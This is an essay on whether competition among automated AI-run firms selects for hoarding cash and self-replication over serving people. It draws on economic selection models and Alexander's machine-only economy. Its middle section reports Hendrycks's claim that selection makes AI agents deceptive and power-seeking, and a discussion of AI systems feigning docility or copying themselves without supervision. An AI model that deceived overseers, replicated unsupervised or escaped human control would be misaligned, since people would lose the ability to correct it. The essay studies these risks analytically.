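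His argument holds only if the leader is far enough ahead. Tyler allows two exceptions, though he considers both unlikely. Two superintelligences might arise at about the same time, which he expects would lead to a struggle between them. Or a university or an open-source project might release the technology, and many superintelligences would then appear at once and compete for an extended period before one won. Such a contest would be short by the standards of human business, but firms that reproduce every month could go through 120 generations in ten years.

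## Does competition favour firms that only accumulate cash?

Suppose that automated firms do found descendants and that the descendants resemble them. Premise 3 is that the firms generating the most cash will found the most descendants. Economists have debated a similar claim about ordinary companies since 1950, and their debate shows that the premise does not distinguish between earning a lot, paying owners a lot, growing fast and lasting a long time. Firms that do well at one of these often do worse at another, so it matters which one competition rewards.

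### The market selection argument

Most economic theory assumes that firms maximise profit, although few managers would say they do. The usual defence is that managers' intentions hardly matter. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) traces this argument to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear. Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business that behaves like a profit maximiser, for whatever reason, prospers and can expand, while any other business tends to lose resources and needs outside money to keep going. On this view, economists can treat firms as if they maximised expected returns, even if managers act out of habit.

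This defence is also a reason to worry about automated firms. Somebody might found a firm to translate school textbooks for countries that cannot afford them, and build that purpose deep into its systems. If Friedman is right, the purpose makes little difference in the long run, because the firm will shrink unless it happens to act as a profit maximiser would.

Alchian was more cautious than Friedman. He thought a firm needs only to do better than its rivals, which may be much less than the best it could do. If every other translation firm wastes half its computing power, one that wastes 40 percent will thrive.

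Sidney Winter, who developed an evolutionary theory of the firm with Richard Nelson, accepted part of the argument. He thought that firms follow rules of thumb because finding the most profitable course takes more calculation than they can manage. The firms with the most profitable rules would retain the most earnings and grow fastest. But Nelson and Winter also pointed out, in a passage quoted in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), that the ranking of rules by profit can change with market conditions. Those conditions change as firms grow, so a rule can become less profitable because the firms using it have grown. Plover's habit of translating fast and checking little pays well while few firms are fast, but once they all are, a firm that checks its work may earn the most.

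Another economist, Tjalling Koopmans, objected to the inference. He argued that if economists believe in profit maximisation because selection produces it, they should assume selection instead and see what it produces. Two pairs of economists later did this and got nearly opposite results.

### Why the best payers die out

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm holds a cash reserve. Its earnings depend partly on luck, so it loses money in some years. The owner can withdraw money at any time. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm fails for good.

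Dutta and Radner defined profit as the value today of all the money that the firm is expected to pay out, with later payments counting for less. They rejected defining it as the value today of everything the firm will ever earn. An owner who maximised that would never withdraw any money, since withdrawals would only bring failure nearer, and the investors would get nothing.

An owner who maximises profit in this sense has to decide whether to keep each dollar in the firm's reserve or pay it out. The reserve provides insurance and may open up better investments, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Above a certain level, a dollar is worth more outside the firm, so the best policy is to fill the reserve to that level and pay out the rest.

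Because this policy caps the reserve, a long enough run of losses will empty it, however high the cap is. Such a run is unlikely on any one occasion, but the firm keeps returning to the cap and facing the same risk. If each round carries a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of surviving 500 rounds is below 1 percent. The profit-maximising firm therefore fails with certainty, and its expected lifetime is finite. The policy is still right for its owner, because a firm that lasted longer would have paid out less.

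Other policies allow a firm to last forever. Suppose that it earns m in an average year, pays out a fixed amount w, starts with a reserve of y, and has yearly earnings with variance s (the square of their standard deviation). If w is less than m, the reserve tends to grow without limit, and

chance of surviving forever = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

Take a firm with average earnings of $100,000, a standard deviation of $100,000 and a starting reserve of $250,000. If it pays out $80,000 a year, its chance of surviving forever is 63 percent. If it pays out $50,000, the chance is 92 percent, and if it pays out nothing, 99 percent.

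In the model, as long as some firms are more productive than others, firms that accumulate cash can attract investors without intending to pay them as much as possible. For example, if investors can get $1.20 of value elsewhere for every dollar, a founder whose project could yield $1.50 has to promise them only $1.20. A profit-maximising founder takes the other 30 cents, but a different founder can leave it in the firm as a reserve against bad years. Both firms attract funding, but only the one that keeps the reserve has a chance of lasting forever.

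If new firms keep arriving, those that can last forever accumulate, while profit maximisers eventually fail. Suppose ten firms start every year. Nine maximise profit and last 20 years on average, and the tenth has an even chance of lasting forever. The number of profit maximisers settles at about 180, while one permanent firm is added every two years on average. After 10,000 years there are about 5,000 permanent firms, and profit maximisers are a small minority. But after 100 years there are only about 50 permanent firms, and they take about 360 years to equal the profit maximisers in number. Dutta and Radner's theorem concerns the very long run, which a population of firms could take centuries to reach.

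The theorem also has an exception that matters for automated firms. If anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, and starting a firm has a cost that cannot be recovered, investors will fund only copies that maximise profit. Each copy still fails in the end, but new ones replace it, so the type persists. Dutta and Radner thought it self-evident that real firms cannot be copied like this, and showed that any delay in copying, however short, restores their result. Copying an automated firm's software might take only hours, a delay that would leave room for other kinds of firm, but perhaps very little.

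The model also omits hostile takeovers, which punish a manager who hoards too much cash, and competition for customers. Dutta and Radner's preliminary work suggested that profit maximisers can survive such competition but are not guaranteed to.

Their result counts against Friedman's argument but is only mildly reassuring about premise 3. Firms that hold money back from their owners are more likely to survive, and the accumulating firm that people fear is one of these. But once a firm has a margin, holding back more helps it little. In the example above, the textbook firm could spend half its average earnings on free translations and still have a 92 percent chance of lasting forever, compared with 99 percent if it put that money into its reserve. Selection for survival alone would therefore be slow to favour saving the money over spending it.

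### Growing on retained earnings

Differences in growth separate firms faster than differences in survival do. In Blume and Easley's model, nobody lends money or invests in another person's firm. Each firm has one owner, who receives the revenue, spends some of it on consumption, and uses the rest to buy the next period's inputs. There are no random good or bad years. A firm with twice the inputs can make twice the output, so reinvestment doesn't bring the falling returns that led the owner in Dutta and Radner's model to start paying out.

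Friedman's claim that competition favours profit maximisers holds in this model between equally patient owners. An owner who maximises profit and consistently earns a higher return drives out an equally patient one who doesn't. If their patience differs, the outcome depends on the return multiplied by a patience factor, which is the value an owner places on satisfaction next period relative to satisfaction now. Suppose one owner has a factor of 0.95 and a firm that turns each dollar into $1.10, giving a product of 1.045. Another has a factor of 0.99 and a firm that turns each dollar into only $1.08, giving a product of 1.069. If the gap persists, the second owner ends up with everything and the more profitable firm shrinks to nothing. Owners who are equally patient and whose firms earn the same return do equally well whatever they like to consume, whether poetry or yachts.

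Blume and Easley found that their model has the same problem Nelson and Winter identified. As some firms grow and others shrink, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profit. The economy may cycle indefinitely or behave chaotically instead of settling down. Although only profit maximisers survive, the economy as a whole may still be wasteful.

The two models differ mainly in what happens to the last dollar a firm retains. An automated firm that can copy its staff for the price of computing power may resemble Blume and Easley's firms while it still has customers to win. When its market fills up, further copies have little to do, and the firm comes to resemble Dutta and Radner's. If it can then found a descendant in a different market, it can invest its money productively again, so reproduction delays the point at which it makes sense to pay the owners.

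Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, drew the gloomiest conclusion from this line of thought. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals they are given, and that governments leave markets almost entirely alone. Nobody programs the firms to grow at all costs. Growth depends on retained earnings, so selection favours the firms that retain the most, and that amount obeys a simple piece of accounting:

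retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − wear and tear − taxes

Selection reduces what firms pay out in wages, taxes and profits. Wages fall to what workers need to stay alive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Pueyo does not assume that they will be, because people consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas present-day machines need scarce minerals. Governments compete for firms, so they have to negotiate over taxes. Firms that pay profits to households probably lose out to firms with no real owner, such as non-profits, or to firms that other firms own.

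Pueyo calls the role of human owners in such an economy "parasitic", in the biological sense. Parasites live off organisms that are better than they are at handling information and at control. Parasites generally die in large numbers and persist by reproducing intensively, which shareholders cannot do. He therefore expects competition to make the flow of profit to people unstable, and thinks the rich have as much to fear as anyone. This gives him some hope, because the powerful have a reason to support a different economic system.

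The weak point in Pueyo's argument is the assumption that firms grow only on their own earnings. A firm that will never pay anybody has nothing to offer an outside investor. Where investors supply most of the money for new firms, a firm that pays well can raise more and may grow faster than one that hoards. The argument is stronger when parent firms finance their own descendants, as Tern did when it put $60,000 of its cash into Plover. Easy copying can therefore favour firms that pay out or firms that hoard, depending on whether investors or parent firms fund the copies.

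His accounting also gives only the direction of the competitive pressure. Tern pays Ines $20,000 of its $100,000 profit, while an identical firm with no owner would keep it all. That difference could take ten years or ten thousand to drive Tern out of business, depending on how quickly it compounds.

### How quickly do spenders fall behind?

The worry extends beyond dividends. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Nick Bostrom argued that people, firms or whole cultures that spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake could lose out to those that do not. Poetry, leisure, clean rivers and safe retirement all cost money that a rival might invest.

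Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought this pressure was real but very weak. In his example, you save 95 percent while everyone else saves 99 percent, and your share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The exact answer depends on what the percentages refer to. The simplest reading is that they are the fractions of income people save, and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. If you save 95 percent and others save 99 percent, then when their wealth has grown 10,000-fold, yours has grown by 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900-fold, and your share has fallen to about 69 percent of what it was.

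You can get Christiano's "about half" by assuming that people save a fraction of their whole wealth in every period. If you keep 95 cents of each dollar and others keep 99, your share shrinks by about 4 percent a period and halves after 17 periods. For the economy to grow 10,000-fold in that time, it would have to grow by about 72 percent per period. If the same growth took 100 periods, at a little under 10 percent each, your share would fall to 1.6 percent of its starting value. The time the growth takes therefore affects your final share if you spend a fixed fraction of your wealth, but not if you spend a fixed fraction of your income.

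The next table uses the simple reading and compares several savers with a rival that saves all its income and grows 10,000-fold.

| Share of income saved | Growth in wealth | Share kept, relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,310-fold | 63% |
| 80% | 1,585-fold | 16% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Tern, in the second row, retains 80 percent of its profit. It ends up far behind the firm with no owner, but it is 1,585 times as rich as when it started, and Ines's payments have grown in proportion. The last row is close to present human behaviour, since Christiano put the world's savings rate at about 25 percent. People who kept spending three-quarters of their income would end up with almost none of the economy, but they would still be ten times as rich as when they started.

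Selection against spending is thus slow relative to growth, but it could still take few years if the economy grows fast enough. A 10,000-fold expansion takes about 310 years at 3 percent annual growth, but only a little over 13 years if the economy doubles annually. In a fast-growing economy, people's share would dwindle within a working lifetime, though they would become very rich in the meantime.

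Being rich in this sense may not help if the things people need are scarce. Pueyo makes this point against Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a minute share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. If most of the growth is in online services, while food still depends on limited land and energy that firms also want, food prices can rise as fast as the firms' wealth. A household with a tiny share of the world's income could then buy only a tiny share of the world's food. Christiano's calculation is therefore much less reassuring about land than about goods that an economy can make in growing quantities.

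His calculation also assumes that all firms earn the same return and differ only in what they do with the money. Differences in how they earn it can have a much larger effect. In the translation example, quick firms doubled in number every year and careful firms every two years. By the time the quick firms had multiplied 10,000-fold, the careful ones would have multiplied 100-fold, and the ratio of careful to quick firms would have fallen to 1 percent of its starting value. The careful firms fell behind because checking reduced their earnings each year, even though they paid their owners no more than the quick firms did.

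A firm that wants to do good will lose very little ground if it makes money as efficiently as its rivals and then gives away 5 percent of its profit. If it instead gives up half its profit to treat its customers better, it falls behind as fast as a firm that spends half its income, unless the customers notice and pay more. Critch, whose production web Christiano was discussing, likewise expected the decisive advantage to come from doing business faster, not from thrift.

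### Who does the selecting?

The choices of customers, investors and regulators determine which firms grow, though the discussion so far has treated competition as something nobody chooses. These groups might favour firms that pursue something better than cash.

Dan Hendrycks thinks competition will leave intelligent firms little choice. In a 2023 paper he argued that AI systems will meet the usual conditions for natural selection, and that selection will make them selfish, as it tends to make living things. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morals. He also thinks AI systems have become harder to understand over the past few decades, and expects competition to continue this trend while people hand over more decisions to them.

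Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. They vary, they pass on their traits, and some have more puppies than others, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. Breeders achieved this by deciding which dogs could reproduce and often killing those that attacked people. Hendrycks's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that his conclusion about selfishness follows only if the selection is blind, whereas people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. The process looks more like domestication, where "everything depends on the desires of the breeders".

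They admit that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also consider whether a selfish system might understand what its breeders wanted and pretend to be docile. They answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce the deceit, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

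Markets are a harder case, because competition can lead to results that nobody chose. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where flying has become much safer over decades of competition between airlines. Passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and an airline that neglects it can be ruined. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become very safe, contrary to early predictions that competing operators would skimp on safety.

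These industries had advantages that automated firms may lack. A crash is impossible to hide, and the people it kills include the airline's own customers. By contrast, the buyers of Plover's medical manuals cannot tell that the translations have become worse, and the people most at risk are patients, who never bought a manual. Economists call a harm or benefit to somebody outside the sale an externality. Customers can domesticate a firm only in ways that they can see and care about. Harmful habits that they can't see can build up over generations of firms, even if no firm intends to deceive anyone. Boudry and Friederich doubted that deceit would build up this way in AI.

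Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats, for example, are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. An animal that escapes human control over its breeding has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources. By this test, an automated firm that can register and fund a descendant without asking anybody is feral, and requiring a person's approval would formally domesticate it. But if Ines approves whichever plan promises the most money, she is still selecting for cash, and the outcome may be much the same as if no approval were required.

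They also doubt it because highly intelligent systems would plan their own evolution instead of submitting to a blind process. But selection continues as long as there are many firms, even if they redesign themselves. If one firm designs its descendants to be kind and another designs them to multiply, the second kind will soon outnumber the first, even though both were designed deliberately.

When Blume and Easley added a capital market to their model, selection shifted from the firms to the people who fund them. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund an unprofitable firm, so no such firm operates and there is nothing for selection to remove. If their beliefs differ, some will fund firms that do not maximise profit. In some of the examples, these investors grow richer and keep those firms alive indefinitely. Blume and Easley counted this as a failure of the market selection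 argument, but it is good news for anyone who wants firms with other purposes to survive, at least while people rather than automated funds own the money.

### Lineages that choose how often to copy themselves

None of these models fully describes a firm that decides how many copies of itself to make. Blume and Easley's firms grow but do not reproduce, and dogs do not plan the size of their breed. Kevin Vallier, of the University of Toledo, tries to account for such decisions in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (2025). He treats a whole lineage as the player in a game, and the individual AI agents as temporary workers that the lineage starts and shuts down. In the translation example, the player would be the lineage made up of Tern, Plover and any firms Plover founds, and choosing how many copies to run would be one of its moves.

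The model has five assumptions:

Rival resources: lineages share a fixed total of capacity, so one lineage's larger share means a smaller share for others.

Utility-guided choice: each lineage picks the mix of agents that best serves its own goals, within its budget and its share of capacity.

A lineage's fitness depends on its return on compute, which is what its agents earn divided by the load they put on the shared capacity.

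Selection follows performance: a lineage with a higher return always grows at a higher rate.

Rare innovation: new types of lineage seldom appear.

Vallier then applies the Price equation, with the return itself as the trait. In the simplest version of the model,

rate of change of the average return = variance of returns + feedback

Feedback is the effect of changes in the mix of lineages on each lineage's return. Under the main theorem, if feedback is always smaller than the variance in returns, the average return keeps rising until all surviving lineages earn the same. For example, if half the capacity earns a return of 6 and half earns 14, the variance is 16. If feedback can cancel at most a quarter of that, the average return initially rises at a rate of at least 12 per unit of time. Any type that always earns less than some mixture of the others dies out.

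The assumption about feedback can fail. Vallier's example is a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, where each type prospers at the expense of another. The types' shares cycle and the average return never rises. Ordinary competition could also break the assumption. As efficient translation firms spread, they undercut one another and the price of a manual falls, so the average return may drop even while every firm becomes more efficient. The less efficient firms would still lose share, but customers would get much of the gain.

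Vallier argues, much as Hendrycks does, that giving an AI system good preferences will not be enough, because less constrained rivals will displace it. He also argues that lineages able to change anything about themselves, including their goals and the way selection works, can escape from any stable arrangement, so only limits on permitted changes can keep them aligned with what people want. The first conclusion follows only if good preferences lower the return, and they raise it if customers pay extra for a trustworthy translator.

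Vallier reports that a proof-checking program has fully verified only two of his seven main results. The other five depend on standard mathematics that the program took as given. One worked example also seems to be wrong. It is meant to show that when capacity is scarce, a lineage does best with a mixture of planners and executors. But each planner earns 8 for a load of 4, and each executor earns 1 for a load of 1. Since the example allows fractions of an agent, a lineage short of capacity would earn most by running only planners.

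A deeper limitation is that the model assumes what premise 3 needs to establish. Vallier stipulates that capacity flows to the lineages with the highest return on compute. If a cloud company rents its machines to the highest bidders, and they pay out of their earnings, this rule may be roughly right. If a government rations electricity, or investors back firms for reasons of their own, capacity will go to different lineages, and the same mathematics implies that whatever traits the government or investors reward will spread.

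## Would automated firms still need human customers?

If firms could get cash only by pleasing people, competition for cash would do people little harm. Tern has no employees who could care about its readers, but it would lose its income if it translated manuals that nobody wanted. Premise 4, that firms meet human wants only when doing so pays, becomes alarming if automated firms can find customers who are not people.

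### What markets do well

Economists' precise version of the reassuring view is the first welfare theorem. A market is in equilibrium when prices have settled so that people want to buy exactly as much of everything as firms want to sell. Under the theorem, this equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods or production could make one person better off without making another worse off. *Welfare economics and the scope of markets* (Starr, 2012) links the theorem to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

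To prove this, suppose a rearrangement would make Ines better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, her new goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their present ones, or they could have bought the new goods and had money left for something extra. The new goods are therefore worth more in total than the present ones. But every firm is already maximising its profit, so no other way of running the firms would produce goods worth more at these prices, and the rearrangement is impossible.

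This proof does not depend on whether people work in the firms or on what the firms care about, so full automation does not weaken it. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) even expect AI shopping agents to bring real markets closer to the theorem's ideal market by researching products and checking prices for people.

The ideal market has to meet demanding conditions, though. There must be no externalities, and no buyer or seller can be big enough to influence a price. People must know what they are buying and be able to buy and sell everything that matters to them. Plover already breaks two of these conditions, since its customers cannot judge its translations and the patients those translations may harm are not its customers. Automated sellers could also gain market power without anybody planning it. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms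 learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There is similar evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

If an AI agent that shops for Ines misjudges her tastes, she gets the wrong goods, much as if she had chosen badly herself. If the agents of millions of people err in the same direction, perhaps because a seller has learned to manipulate them, prices stop reflecting what people want, and firms that follow those prices produce the wrong things for everyone. Hadfield and Koh note that independent errors would cancel out in a large market, but agents that all run on the same model are unlikely to err independently.

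Even a perfect market measures wants by what buyers can and will pay. A hospital in a poor district might offer $300 for a translated ventilator manual, while a collector offers $3,000 for the manual of an antique motorcycle. If Tern has time for only one, it serves the collector, and the outcome can still be Pareto efficient, because helping the hospital would make someone else worse off. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) compares buying to voting, with richer people getting more votes, and suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The theorem would still hold if one person owned everything and nobody else had anything to spend.

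### Lisi's optimism

Garrett Lisi had this kind of market discipline in mind when he welcomed machine-run corporations in his answer for Edge. He called existing corporations sociopaths that act without love or care for human beings, but thought they had also been a great force for good. Their boards already delegate a good deal, and he expected them to delegate more to computers until machines made the strategic decisions. People would then get more advanced goods at very little cost, and more leisure if they wanted it.

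He thought machines would cater to people because the first ones with superhuman intelligence would be expensive and need enormous amounts of electricity, so they would have to earn money to survive. He was much more afraid of governments, which he expected to operate the first superintelligent machines. A corporation has to offer something somebody will buy, whereas a government writes its own laws and can tax, punish and fight.

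Lisi wrote that the machines would be motivated to serve people "at least for a while", but did not explain what would end that period. His own argument suggests it could end because machines need to earn money, but not necessarily from people. A machine has to pay its electricity bill, but it can do so with money from any source. If the power company is also automated, it may spend its revenue on turbines, and the turbine maker may spend its revenue on steel.

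### A battery company without drivers

In a 2016 essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a battery company that ends up with no human customers. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each replacement raises profits, and drivers still buy the cars that use its batteries. Then an automated investment fund becomes the owner, and the drivers disappear too, because the company now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between automated companies.

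If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies, which would build mines, railways and robot factories for one another. Alexander points out that such an economy would show all the usual signs of growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes gross domestic product (GDP) as "a production account, not a theory of value". GDP counts a new robot factory as investment even if nothing produced as a result ever reaches a person.

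In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts payment in money or in the other's product. The two companies form a closed production loop, a set of firms that supply one another and can keep growing without selling anything to people.

Suppose that a robot mines 3 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and that building a robot takes 2 tonnes. A hundred robots mine 300 tonnes, which is enough for 150 new robots. Those mine 450 tonnes, enough for 225. In general,

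growth per generation = steel mined by one robot ÷ steel needed to build one robot

which here is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. After ten generations there are nearly 5,800 robots, and after forty there are more than a billion. No person has bought anything.

The example leaves out everything else a robot needs. If the two companies must also trade half a tonne of steel per robot for chips and electricity, only 2.5 tonnes remain and growth falls to 1.25. If they must trade a full tonne, the number of robots stays constant, and if they must trade more, it shrinks. The same happens if the good ore runs out and a robot mines less in its lifetime. But if the suppliers of chips and electricity are also automated and have a use for steel, they join the loop.

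So the loop has to include almost everything that industry uses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how this might happen. Until now, adding machines has eventually stopped raising output because there were too few people to work with them. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, industry could extract its own materials, build its own robots, factories and power plants, and make the chips used to train the next AI systems. Doubling all of this industry would then at least double its output.

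Alexander did not claim to know whether a loop of that size could form by accident. He linked to a case where two pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. This shows that automated sellers can enter an unintended cycle. But it is weak evidence that a loop of factories could start the same way, because the two sellers were not producing anything and a price can keep rising without ore or electricity.

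### Who would pay for the first hundred robots?

Alexander himself raises the best objection to the loop. At the beginning there are people and no companies, so the first companies must sell to people. Later companies can sell to earlier ones, but every company exists because it helps, directly or indirectly, to satisfy a human want. Nobody would pay to start a closed loop because nobody wants one, and even a very rich person who could afford it would have no reason to.

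McAllester's model supports the objection. It describes a fully automated economy run to maximise the total value of what people consume, at the prices they are willing to pay. Goods that only firms use, such as car engines, have no consumer price, but the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich showed that one can calculate a "shadow price" for each. At an optimum, every activity in use breaks even at these prices and no unused activity would make a profit. In this model, Alexander's two companies end up with a surplus of steel or robots, which they offer to consumers. If consumers would pay nothing for it, the companies cannot cover the cost of any land or power that has another use, and they close.

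However, the model describes a single moment. In a growing loop, the surplus steel is used to build more robots instead of being sold to consumers, so nobody finds out whether they want it. McAllester himself warns that the economy might have "alignment vulnerabilities" as it evolves.

An investor could also start a loop in order to take something out of it later. With a hundred robots, she could sell 100 tonnes of steel per generation and still replace every robot that wears out. If she waits ten generations, she can sell nearly 5,800 tonnes per generation, and the longer she waits, the more she can sell. A human investor will presumably want to spend some of it before she dies, but a firm that reinvests everything may never start selling. A loop therefore needs only an ordinary investment whose owner never cashes it in.

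The historical argument has another gap, because a firm that began by serving people can later find other customers. Moravec's asteroid division, for instance, had human customers at first. Suppose that people and their companies order $500,000 of translations from Tern each year, and that this grows by 3 percent annually. Automated firms that serve no people order only $50,000, but their orders grow by 50 percent annually. After ten years, human orders have risen to about $670,000 and the automated firms' orders to almost $2.9 million. The human share of Tern's business has fallen from 91 percent to 19 percent, even though Tern has never turned a human customer away.

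Alexander considers firms with purposes of their own, such as an automated charity that a philanthropist sets up to support mathematics research. He reasons that if the charity holds 0.1 percent of the money, 0.1 percent of the economy will serve mathematics and the other 99.9 percent will serve people. This holds only while the shares stay the same. If the charity's wealth grows by 10 percent a year and everyone else's by 3 percent, the charity will own half of all wealth after about 105 years.

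A reader commenting on the essay as Graeme objected that nobody can replace seven billion consumers the way a company replaces managers. Even if almost everyone became economically obsolete, he argued, a few million very wealthy owners of the first AI systems would remain. He also thought the economy could change only as fast as people put AI in charge of things, which would leave time to choose something else. This is a good argument against a sudden change. In the Tern example, though, nobody was put out of business and nobody needed to make a decision, so it isn't obvious when people would realize there was something to stop.

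### Drift through a hundred suppliers

Alexander thought people might also lose their influence because of long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies lie between a mine and the nearest person, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up doing something that has little to do with what anybody wants. As a real example, he cited investors who were considering floating platforms halfway between New York and London to exploit tiny delays between the two financial markets. He was not sure whose needs this served.

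Errors in a supply chain do not usually multiply from layer to layer, because the customer at the end of the chain corrects every layer, including the many she has never heard of. A company that makes the wrong screws loses the order, and if drivers stop buying cars, the orders for batteries, lithium and mining equipment all fall. If errors did multiply, and each layer preserved 99 percent of what the next layer wanted, 37 percent would survive a hundred layers. At 95 percent, only 0.6 percent would survive.

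The correction works only on mistakes that lose somebody a sale. Plover's faulty manuals don't lose it sales, because its customers cannot see the faults. The correction also misses mistakes that make money for everyone in the chain at the expense of outsiders, and Alexander's floating platforms may be an example. Long chains are therefore most worrying where quality is hard to judge, and much less worrying for products like screws, whose quality is easy to check.

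Alexander did not expect any of this to happen. He thought the real future would be much stranger, and that superintelligence was too unstable for people to have time to build an economy around it. The ascended economy was his guess about what would happen if AI were difficult to build, improved without sudden leaps, and made the economy grow fast. He took these assumptions from the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, but left out Hanson's workforce of simulated human minds.

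### Can machines supply the demand?

Moravec's observation that robots don't buy things suggests that firms cannot do without people. The robots' owners could do the buying instead, and *The AI Layoff Trap* includes a condition for this to work. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earned $60,000 with AI that costs $20,000, the worker finds other income worth half the old wage, and workers spend 80 percent of their income on the industry's products. The industry loses $24,000 in sales. The firm's owners gain $40,000, so they have to spend 60 percent of that on the same products to make up for the loss. If the worker finds no other income, the industry loses $48,000 in sales, which the owners cannot make up for even by spending their entire gain.

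The $20,000 that the firm pays for AI is income for whoever receives it, which this calculation leaves out. The money might go to an automated computing company that spends it on chips, and the chipmaker might then spend it on machinery. Those purchases are also demand, although no person makes them.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, puts this kind of spending at the centre of his theory. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, observes that economists usually treat people as agents, whose spending is consumption, and machines as objects, whose upkeep is investment. He describes both in the same way. People use food and machines use electricity, but both absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves, and both supply labour. The number of each follows the same rule:

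number next period = growth factor × number now

where the growth factor depends on how much each person or machine absorbs. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, adds that absorbing resources does not require consciousness or a soul.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) works out a simple case in which people and machines share a fixed amount of land. The numbers below are invented, but the method is Korinek's. One person supplies 1 unit of labour and one machine supplies 4. Output is the square root of total labour, because each extra unit of labour on the same land adds less than the one before. A person and a machine each need 0.1 units of output to survive and replace themselves. The combined population grows until output only just covers its upkeep, which can happen with different mixes of people and machines.

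| Economy | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| As many people as possible | 133 | 67 | 20 |
| Machines only | 0 | 400 | 40 |

With 67 machines, the land supports 133 people instead of 100, because each of those machines adds more than it uses. But the same land can support 400 machines and no people. In that economy, every product is sold, and no goods pile up in Moravec's warehouses. Korinek rejects as a fallacy the belief that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". In the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he concludes that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible.

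This shows that a machine economy could function, but not that ours will become one. In Korinek's model, the outcome depends on who has a claim to the land and to the output beyond upkeep. If people have that claim, machines get their upkeep and people get the rest, as in the second row of the table. If machines have it, the economy can end up like the one in the third row.

Korinek then lets machines become more and more productive. The value of human labour and the number of people both fall towards zero, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

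People keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep, so that machines in effect own nothing.

Machines have no use for the land, energy and other fixed resources that go into the things people consume.

Machines depend on some product that only human labour can supply.

Full automation rules out the last of these conditions. The condition about resources also looks hard to meet, since computers and people both need energy, although machines might be able to run in deserts where nobody can farm. People would therefore have to rely almost entirely on ownership. Demand from human customers is not one of the conditions, because in this model people can spend only what they earn or own.

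Korinek uses horses as an example of how a partnership can end. Horses worked alongside people for centuries, until tractors replaced them on farms. Farmers had bought a great deal of hay and oats because the horses' work was worth the expense, so the demand for feed could not protect horses from being replaced. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, suggests that people could lose their present economic position in a similar way. For most of history land was scarce and people were expendable. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce factor, and AI may reverse this.

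His evidence that the change has begun is less convincing. He divides annualized American spending in the second quarter of 2018 into $13.9 trillion of consumption, absorbed by people, and $3.6 trillion of investment, absorbed by machines. But that investment includes new houses, and most of the rest pays for equipment that helps make things for people. Spending on machines shows that machines are displacing people only if that spending never leads back to consumption, and the national accounts do not record whether it does.

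### When buyers cannot tell machines apart

In Korinek's model, machines can win because they own resources. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines can win even though people own everything, including the firms and the electricity. Firms maximise profit, and competition is perfect. People can cut the power to any machine but cannot rewrite its software.

The supply of electricity is fixed. Machines wear out after one round of production, so each must be replaced. A machine's software determines how it splits its output between consumption goods and new machines. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, software included, and then uses its remaining electricity to make consumption goods. The efficient type makes exactly one copy. Suppose a machine can produce 3 units in total. The efficient type makes 1 copy and 2 units of consumption goods. A mutant with a small error in its code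 makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of consumption goods.

If buyers can read the software, the price of the mutant's copies can be zero, so the owner's only income is the 1.9 units of consumption goods. Competition has raised the price of electricity until running a machine costs 2 units, so the owner would lose money by running the mutant and leaves it switched off. Ely and Szentes show that an efficient economy can be stable in this case.

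If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The mutant's line then grows by 10% each generation while the efficient machines only replace themselves, so after 50 generations there are 117 times as many mutants as at the start. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

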